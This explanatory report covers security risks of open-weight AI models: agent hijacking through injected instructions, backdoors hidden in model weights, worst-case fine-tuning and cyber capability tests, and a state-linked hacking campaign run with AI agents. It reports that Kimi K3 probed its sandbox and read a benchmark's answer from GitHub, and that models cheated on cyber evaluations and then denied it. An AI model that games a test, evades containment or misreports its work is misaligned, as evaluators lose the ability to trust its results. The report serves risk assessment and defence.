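Weak safeguards can also hurt people who use a model for honest work. Companies increasingly run models as agents that read email, browse websites and edit code. An attacker can hide instructions in a message or web page that the agent may follow instead of its user's request. CAISI calls this agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection.

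In a 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. The ratio doesn't measure how often either group followed them. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. A government office or defence supplier that let a vulnerable agent access its mail could give a foreign intelligence service a way into its network.

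CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 the following year was more encouraging. The testers planted attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation. None hijacked the model. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Open-weight models are evidently not always easy to hijack, and a business that adopts one can limit the damage from a hijacking by restricting what its agents can access.

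### Altered copies with hidden behaviour

A business that downloads an open-weight model may receive a file that somebody has tampered with. The tampering can add a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears in the input.

To show how little it takes to plant a backdoor, the security company ProjectDiscovery hid one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, using a public dataset and a rented chip, Help Net Security reports. When the researchers ran the model through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, it worked as an assistant until the trigger appeared, then gave away the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe developed an attack called BadEngram, which targets a memory component that some newer models, including DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, use to retrieve what they have learned. In one controlled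 experiment, the researchers planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of the model's parameters. Both attacks were demonstrations, and neither team showed that criminals or spies have done the same.

A backdoor is a different problem from weak refusals. A model with weak refusals helps users who want to do harm, and testers can discover this by making harmful requests. A backdoor harms the user, and the request that triggers it may be entirely innocent. Better refusal training would therefore not stop it, and a model that refuses every dangerous question could still contain a backdoor.

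Testers are also unlikely to find a backdoor by trying prompts. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four words, each from a vocabulary of 50,000:

50,000⁴ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences

Trying every possible trigger at a million prompts a second would take about 200,000 years. This example uses invented numbers, and a real trigger might be easier to guess, but an ordinary safety test covers only a few hundred or a few thousand prompts.

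For this reason, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise businesses to establish where a model came from before they examine how it behaves. They write that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A developer can cryptographically sign its weights so that customers can confirm they have the file it published. The companies recommend treating an unsigned model as an open risk. Some model files can be dangerous even before anyone runs the model, because attackers have hidden malicious programs in a common file format that can execute code as it loads.

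A signature protects against tampering after publication, but not against a backdoor planted by the original developer. Researchers at the security company F5 raise this concern about Chinese open-weight models, whose developers mostly don't disclose their training data, and add that models from other countries have security limitations too. A customer who distrusts the developer can still restrict what the model can access, which limits what could be stolen through a backdoor.

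## How evaluators estimate what a model could do for an attacker

Weak refusals matter only if the model could do real damage. Evaluators assess this with capability tests, refusal tests, uplift trials and worst-case tests. People often quote a result from one kind of test as if it came from another.

### What each kind of test measures

In a capability test, evaluators first make sure the model won't refuse, then give it tasks and score its work. To prevent refusals, developers can use a "helpful-only" version trained to answer everything, while outsiders often have to rely on jailbreaks. The score measures how well the model does those tasks, but not whether a person could turn the answers into an attack.

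A refusal test counts how often the model declines harmful requests. It does not measure skill, since a highly capable model can refuse every request, and the answers from a model that never refuses can be useless.

Uplift trials are the only tests that directly measure how much a model helps people complete a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with the model or an alternative, such as a search engine, and compare how many in each group complete the same task. If 26 of 100 volunteers succeed with the model and 20 of 100 with the search engine, the uplift is six percentage points, but chance alone could easily produce that difference in groups this small. Trials are also slow, and for weapons work they have to rely on harmless substitute tasks.

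In a worst-case test, evaluators act as the attacker. They remove the model's refusals and train it further in a dangerous subject before running capability tests. Zhang lists the three usual methods for assessing misuse risks: automated tests, probing by experts and uplift trials. Fine-tuning a model for harm before testing it is a more recent addition.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

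The developer of a closed model can reasonably test it together with its filters and account checks, because attackers have to get past them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove those safeguards and retrain the model. Yet developers of earlier open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this a key flaw.

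Evaluators who test only the released version of a model can miss what an attacker could get it to do. Researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on a set of long written questions about making biological threats. The released model scored zero because it always refused, while human experts scored about 20%. After the researchers trained away the refusals and improved its biology skills, the model beat the experts.

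Attackers can improve a model's skills as well as remove its refusals. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models that had been fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. People can also combine old weights with better tools years after release, so a test before release has to leave some margin for methods that nobody has tried yet.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance. They choose its instructions, its tools, how long it may run and how many attempts it gets. They also choose the scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. A poor choice in any of these can lower the score. For example, a capable model that runs out of time scores zero, the same as a model that can't do the task at all.

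The number of attempts alone makes a large difference. Take a model that solves a certain puzzle 5% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

That gives 5% for one attempt and 46% for twelve. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so further attempts add less. Wallace and colleagues allow for this by raising k to a power α. If α is 0.5, twelve attempts count as about three and a half independent ones, and the chance of at least one success falls to 16%.

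Some models stop working on a task too early. In a paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks on a software exploit benchmark than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 often stopped after concluding that the flaw couldn't be exploited. It also cost much less to run, so a tester who made it keep going might have got a higher score.

A model that gets a high score without cheating can do the task, whereas a low score shows only that these testers, with these tools, didn't get it to. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but can't establish that it is safe. Low scores are more convincing when testers report how hard they tried and show that extra effort had stopped helping.

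### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger of its two versions, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and cyber operations. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least $1 million of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

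The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain results so that it produces them more often. Rewarding answers to unsafe requests brought refusals close to 0% while largely preserving the model's general abilities. For biology, they also trained the model to search the web and work through specialist material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cyber operations, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break into a program and retrieve hidden text.

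They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. In biology they used a helpful-only version of o3, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

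| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on creating biological threats | About 20% | Lower | About level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
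| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly higher |

OpenAI calculated the expert scores in different ways, so they can't be compared across rows. The fine-tuned model beat the experts only on the long written answers. Compared with the experts, it did worst at correcting protocols, which is closer to the troubleshooting a novice in a laboratory would need.

Published results for the know-how test differ. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned version one point above o3, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists o3 as the top scorer. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version and the card covers the final release, which may explain some of the difference. A gap of about one point is too small to rank the two models, so they were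 practically level on this test, although o3 was closed and anyone could soon download gpt-oss.

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio ran four further tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. According to OpenAI, SecureBio's broader assessment, which included manual testing by experts, rated the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

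Fine-tuning helped much less with cyber operations. On professional-level challenges held out of training, the model improved slightly at most and stayed about three points behind o3. No model completed any of OpenAI's five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its results. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches.

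None of the other methods the researchers tried raised the cyber scores by more than four points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay hidden inside a live network probably couldn't.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, because another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests. Both conclusions contributed to the decision to publish.

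The study is good evidence of what its hypothetical attackers could do with the model, since few of them would have training methods as good as OpenAI's. It is weaker evidence of the most the model could be made to do, because the training sets were small, the scaffolds were simple, and nobody tried to restore the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

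### "No worse than existing open models"

Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models was a reasonable way for OpenAI to estimate the marginal risk of releasing it. But the researchers fine-tuned only their own model, so the comparison was somewhat skewed and made gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was.

One problem with this standard is that it shifts as other models are released. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. While OpenAI was still testing, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out and were competitive with the fine-tuned model. Those releases made it easier to justify publishing gpt-oss, although it was no less capable than before. Publishing gpt-oss could in turn make the next model easier to justify.

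Small advances can also go undetected. Suppose a test can't reliably detect differences smaller than four points, and each new model scores three points more than the last. Every developer could truthfully report no significant advance over the previous model, yet after five releases the best open-weight score would be 15 points higher.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open-weight models to High or beyond without any single large step, so they recommend considering absolute risk too. For gpt-oss, the High threshold served as the check on absolute risk. A developer that only compared its model with existing open-weight models would have no reason to withhold it if another developer had already released a similarly capable one.

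### Why scores can mislead

A model may have seen a test's questions and answers during training, a problem called contamination. It can then score well from memory but fail on a new problem of the same kind. Models with web access can also look up the answers. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its cyber challenges, and for biology it created a new test from 52 laboratory protocols that scientists had used themselves. The scientists had changed several steps in any protocol that drew on published work.

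Developers can also tune a model to popular benchmarks without copying the answers. Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* (July 2026) that Kimi K3 had exceptionally strong benchmark scores but also some brittleness. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Kimi K3's developer, but users can check for themselves whether a model does as well on their own work as on the published tests.

Even an accurate score comes from a setting unlike a real attack. A capture-the-flag puzzle always has a solution, whereas a real network may have no flaw the attacker can find. OpenAI's cyber ranges were simpler than a company's systems. Most of its biology tests used harmless questions about difficult steps, and a novice whose experiment has failed may not know enough to describe the problem. Since gpt-oss handles only text, it couldn't examine a photograph of the experiment either. Wallace and colleagues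 consider poor results more informative than good ones, because failing an easy simulation suggests that a model lacks skills it would need in a real attack, but passing doesn't prove that it has all of them. This holds only if the testers have elicited the model's abilities well.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI stopped reporting results on its high-school-level cyber challenges because they had become too easy. Evaluators can't tell which model is more dangerous when all of them score near the top, or which is closer to succeeding when all of them score zero, as on OpenAI's cyber ranges. Uniformly high scores are the bigger problem for a developer that wants to show its model is safe. According to Zhang, Anthropic warned in February 2026 that clearly ruling out its next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" with current methods.

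### Kimi K3 and the answer on GitHub

Models sometimes pass a test by finding the answer somewhere the testers didn't intend. In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had done this in the company's test of defensive cyber skills. The model was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it off the open internet. It checked which websites it could reach, found that GitHub was one of them, copied the benchmark's official files from there and read the solution.

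GitHub was on a list of sites permitted for software maintenance, according to *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026). Most other websites were blocked. Kimi K3 didn't break through any barrier, although headlines described the incident as an escape.

Press reports also left it unclear who ran this test. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Frontier ran it independently, using software that UK AISI makes freely available. Frontier's own post, which Paganini quotes, is consistent with this and describes what happened "in our case". The software, Inspect, is a framework that users configure themselves. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* refers to a sandbox "from" UK AISI, which could suggest that the institute ran the test. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*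 (Ticong, 2026) reports that UK AISI called Frontier's claims inaccurate and irresponsible, and that Frontier said it had not meant to allow internet access.

If Frontier had checked only the final answer, it would have recorded a success on a task that Kimi K3 never solved. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded that the model lacks guardrails and is therefore "a very good hacking model", according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). The incident is poor evidence for that, because downloading public files from a permitted website takes little hacking skill, and closed models take shortcuts too. UK AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations by doing something prohibited or outside the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos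 Preview in 7.8%. The models often failed to admit the cheating when questioned.

Experienced testers also have trouble containing models. UK AISI published an incident report after comparing two of its own cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. Agents based on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions online, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Frontier recommends blocking all network access by default and checking the model's commands and network traffic as well as its answers. These checks also help with elicitation because they show whether a failed model was close to succeeding.

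### Who tests, and when

Before release, the developer decides who may test a model and what they may see. OpenAI let SecureBio assess the fine-tuned gpt-oss. It also asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. It gave them an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. It declined to use stronger scaffolds in all the tests because it expected little improvement, so readers have to trust OpenAI's judgement on this point.

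Anyone with suitable hardware can test an open-weight model after release without the developer's permission, which is an advantage over closed models. But by then the developer can't withdraw the weights if the results are bad. Offering the model as a service first gives outsiders time to test it before the weights are released. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, which gave outsiders up to 11 days. According to NIST, CAISI and UK AISI described their cyber tests of the model as preliminary.

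Outside testers can remove a model's refusals cheaply, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. Improving the model's skills is harder, and a study on the scale of OpenAI's needs specialists, training data and a large computing budget. The developer is usually best equipped to do that work, but it also has the strongest interest in a reassuring result.

Much of this testing is voluntary. Zhang notes that many large AI companies have promised to test for the most severe risks, although it is largely unknown whether they would keep these promises under pressure. It is hard to count the capable models released without a published safety evaluation. When a model has none, the developer may have tested it without publishing the results, or may not have tested it at all.

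## Cyber tests of open-weight models

Much of the public evidence on how well open-weight models can hack comes from three tests. UK AISI's narrow tasks measure individual skills. ExploitBench measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into an attack, and The Last Ones requires a model to attack a simulated company network from start to finish. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench and The Last Ones to assess Kimi K3, a few days before Moonshot published its weights.

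### Narrow tasks

A narrow task is a self-contained puzzle in one area of hacking, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites, breaking encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. UK AISI has 96 of these tasks and uses 70 to compare models over time. It grades each task by the experience a person would typically need to solve it.

| Level | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
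|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model gets five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the closed models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. The open-weight models matched the same closed models when UK AISI ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each. The testers did not specially tune their set-up for the open-weight models, and they think the results slightly understate what these models can do.

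The open-weight models were also cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks for which Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices.

The strongest closed models are well beyond this level. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced a year later, completed such tasks 73% of the time.

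### ExploitBench

Many earlier tests counted an attack as successful if the model made a program crash. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) argues that this leaves out the hardest part, turning the crash into control of the program. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in Chrome and other browsers. V8 runs on billions of devices and is unusually well protected. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a full working exploit for any one of these flaws.

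The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. The test therefore resembles an attack on someone who hasn't installed an update. The grading software awards up to 16 "flags" for progress through five stages. It checks the more advanced flags against secret values that change on every run, so those flags are hard to fake.

Lee and Brumley tested nine models in this way in the spring of 2026. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which two open-weight models and Mythos Preview reached each stage in the best of three runs.

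| Stage | Flags | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Mythos Preview (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code | 2 | 38 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the fault | 3 | 13 | 16 | 37 |
| Gain some control inside V8's protective barrier | 4 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Extend that control beyond the barrier | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Take over the program | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The final flag is for arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any code they choose on the target. Mythos Preview achieved this on 18 flaws. None of the eight models then publicly available achieved it under the standard set-up, although GPT-5.5 did once when the researchers ran it through OpenAI's own coding tool.

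CAISI reports a model's ExploitBench score as the percentage of available flags it collected, which is not the percentage of flaws it could exploit. Suppose that all 16 flags are available for every flaw, and that a model triggers every fault, collects all five flags for the first two stages and never gets any further:

5 ÷ 16 ≈ 31%

A model can therefore score nearly a third without producing a single usable attack.

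### The Last Ones

UK AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The model starts inside the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must map the network, exploit flaws, steal login details and move from machine to machine. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

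The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. Testers usually report the average number of steps a model completes. This average exaggerates how close a model is to finishing, because later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out.

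In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the next-highest average, at 16 steps. GLM-5.2 later kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. UK AISI notes that a model may stall like this because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

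UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026 and updated it on 12 August. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. In the table, the ExploitBench average for the US models and GLM-5.2's result for arbitrary code execution come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

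| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

At hacking, Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model a month earlier, but clearly worse than the strongest closed models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench. A model that triggered every fault and went no further would score about the same, although Kimi K3 may have reached its score with a different mix of flags.

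The comparison depends heavily on which closed models go into the average, and Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that they were unnamed. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, both on general sale, which put Kimi K3 six to nine points behind them. Small differences between publications shouldn't carry much weight, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's earlier report and 24% in the joint assessment.

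On the cyber range The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems when it is directed to and given network access. UK AISI had said almost the same about Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in any of this work.

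### The combined score

CAISI also combines results from different tests into one number for each model. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) compares the method to an exam, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. A statistical procedure estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, which makes it possible to compare models that did not all attempt the same tasks. On the resulting scale:

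odds of success = 10^((model's score − task's difficulty) ÷ 400)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A gain of 400 points multiplies them by ten. For a task that a model solves 20% of the time, the calculation goes as follows:

odds before = 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25

odds after = 0.25 × 10 = 2.5

new success rate = 2.5 ÷ (1 + 2.5) ≈ 71%

The same 400 points would raise a success rate of 1% to about 9%, and a rate of 80% to about 98%. The Decoder describes the gain as a tenfold rise in the probability of solving a task, which can't be right, because a tenfold rise would turn 20% into 200%.

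In May 2026 CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 across five subjects, including cyber. The 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

The method relies on the strong assumption that one number can describe a model's ability in cyber operations, where a model can be good at finding flaws and poor at long attacks. CAISI calculated Kimi K3's cyber score from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores drew on more kinds of task. The institutes therefore gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, but readers can't tell from that margin whether a model that struggles with a browser engine would also struggle with a badly configured company website.

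### How much ten attempts can establish

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which makes 10% the obvious estimate of its success rate. But ten attempts are very few. A standard calculation gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with each result:

| Completions in ten attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (Kimi K3) | 0.3% to 45% |
| 6 (a leading closed model) | 26% to 88% |
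| 7 (a leading closed model) | 35% to 93% |

Kimi K3 is probably less reliable than the other two models. If two models had the same true completion rate, a gap as large as one completion against six would appear only about 6% of the time, and one against seven about 2% of the time. Kimi K3's lower average of 17 steps also suggests that it is less reliable. However, its interval overlaps both of the others, so the completion counts alone don't prove the difference.

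The uncertainty matters a great deal to an attacker, who would need two or three attempts on average to succeed once if the true rate is 45%, but more than 300 if it is 0.3%. If the rate really is 10% and the attempts are independent, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts would cost at most $15,000 at the hosting prices discussed earlier.

The ExploitBench result is firmer. If Kimi K3 could achieve arbitrary code execution on 10% of such tasks, it would have only about a 1% chance of failing all 41. But all 41 flaws are in the same browser engine, and many programs that attackers target have weaker defences.

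### What the tests leave out

Nobody defends the network in The Last Ones, and the model starts inside it. Triggering an alert has no consequences, so the model can make thousands of attempts that might get it detected on a real company's network. The designers also made sure that a route to the data exists.

A real attacker has to get into a system first, but that may be easier where somebody has already broken in. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI agent that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made in a system. It warns that agents could exploit past break-ins that the victims had not fully cleaned up.

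There is less evidence about power stations and other infrastructure, which matter most to national security. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, UK AISI's separate range for industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence of how well it would handle industrial equipment.

Other features of the tests may make models look weaker than they would be in use. The model works alone, but a criminal using it could step in when it got stuck. UK AISI stops each run on the range at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. Prompting can also raise or lower results. When Lee and Brumley's software reminded models to keep going or submit their work, Kimi K2.6 reached the third stage of ExploitBench on three flaws instead of none. The same reminders cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's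 count from 16 to 8.

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed US models. That is the right way to compare abilities, but most attackers can't get an unfiltered copy of the best closed models, while they can download Kimi K3. In CyberDualEval, the comparison of ten models described earlier, the strictest closed models completed none of the risky tasks with their filters on, while the open-weight models completed about 60%. An open-weight model may therefore be more useful to an attacker with no special access, even if it is less capable.

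RAND recommends that cyber evaluations include active defenders. UK AISI plans cyber ranges with monitoring and live incident response, partly because it expects undefended ranges to become too easy for the strongest models.

### Irregular's assessment

The security firm Irregular separately tested its own copy of Kimi K3 on three sets of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes strong results on the first, Atomic Tasks, which consists of limited technical problems. The model was particularly good at adapting publicly known techniques and checking that each stage had worked before moving on.

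Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a benchmark of longer attacks with several phases. It explains that models often do well at individual tasks but fail when they must put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the benchmark. Closed models began to solve some scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to do so. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but never a whole scenario.

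FrontierCyber tests whether models can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and systems. Kimi K3 made some progress but had no verified successes. Irregular attributes Kimi K3's remaining disadvantage more to weaker reliability over long operations than to a lack of cybersecurity knowledge. This fits the model's results on The Last Ones, where it completed the whole attack once and on average got about halfway through the steps. Irregular doesn't say how many scenarios Kimi K3 solved or how many attempts it needed, so its result is evidence that the model can do such work but can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

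### Results for newer models

Open-weight developers have released stronger models since the joint assessment. UK AISI's list of publications up to 26 October 2026 includes no cyber test of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1, MiMo V2.6 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most available figures come from developers, competitors and independent researchers.

GLM-5.3 shows the largest change. Z.AI reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. That would put it far above Kimi K3 and close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July. Z.AI's table lists Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at 78%, according to EvoLink, which sells access to GLM-5.3.

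GLM-5.3 may not be able to do what Mythos Preview does, even with a similar total score. Nine of ExploitBench's 16 flags, or 56%, are for work that stays inside V8's protective barrier, so a model could in principle score 54% without ever taking over a program. Z.AI acknowledges that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and confirming flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations. The number of tasks on which GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution would be more informative than its overall score.

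Z.AI produced this improvement without changing the base model, the version that comes out of pretraining. The company says it did not train GLM-5.3 specifically for cybersecurity and that the skills emerged as it expanded reinforcement learning. If so, a developer can greatly increase a model's hacking ability by accident while trying to make it better at programming. That would also mean a cyber test of one version may not reliably predict the abilities of the next.

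Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, in this case those of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at general tasks, because Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced hacking out of those answers. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Even if it is correct, GLM-5.3's gains suggest that filters on closed models won't hold back open-weight ones for long, because developers can build the missing skills through their own training.

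CyberDualEval independently tested three of the newer models, GLM-5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each completed about 60% of the risky tasks, but these included demonstrating flaws as well as exploiting them, so the results aren't comparable with ExploitBench scores.

The main evidence on Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the company's measures to limit hacking skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. No outside group had verified these results when Moonshot announced them in October.

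## Attacks and defence in which open-weight models have been used

Hackers linked to a government have used an open-weight model in a large espionage campaign. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organisations with AI agents running mainly on DeepSeek. It is less clear whether the group needed the weights to be public.

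### The Vapor Panda campaign

The group ran its agents through ARTEX, a framework for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one. ARTEX supplies hacking tools, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides the work among several agents, as iTnews explains.

CrowdStrike watched agents directed by one ARTEX controller server attack organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers. At times the controller was open to the internet, which let CrowdStrike recover transcripts of the agents' work, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

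Press reports give three very different figures for the size of the campaign, because they count different things.

| Organisations | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| More than 200 | All those the group targeted |
| About 140 | Those CrowdStrike believes the group got into, some with only moderate confidence |
| 9 | Those where CrowdStrike confirmed what the group did after getting in, including installing software for continued access |

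The middle figure, 140, comes from a CrowdStrike estimate reported in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026). The company said that about 70% of the targets were confirmed victims or showed signs of a successful intrusion, but the article doesn't separate the two, so the nine organisations are a minimum. CrowdStrike also saw the group try passwords at 12 or more other organisations, though those attempts may not have succeeded.

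### What the operator and the agents did

A human operator chose the targets and goals, and the model decided which commands to run. The transcripts include instructions in Chinese, labelled as human, at points where the agents needed a decision. The agents tried several routes into a network at once and switched when one failed.

The operator sometimes gave the agents more than instructions. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a file taken from the body's mail server in 2022, which a novice with the same software would not have had. The keys in the file still worked, probably because nobody had changed them, and the agents used them to read staff email.

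CrowdStrike told Kapko that a human intruder typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas the agents could exceed 1,500. Agents work by trial and error and waste many of their commands, so they don't get proportionally more done. The model mainly saved labour for a skilled group. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, said the attacks involved nothing new apart from their speed and scale.

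### Whether the weights needed to be public

DeepSeek publishes its weights and also sells access to its models. Vapor Panda could have used DeepSeek's own service, another company's service or a private copy. Only a private copy would have hidden its requests from every outside company.

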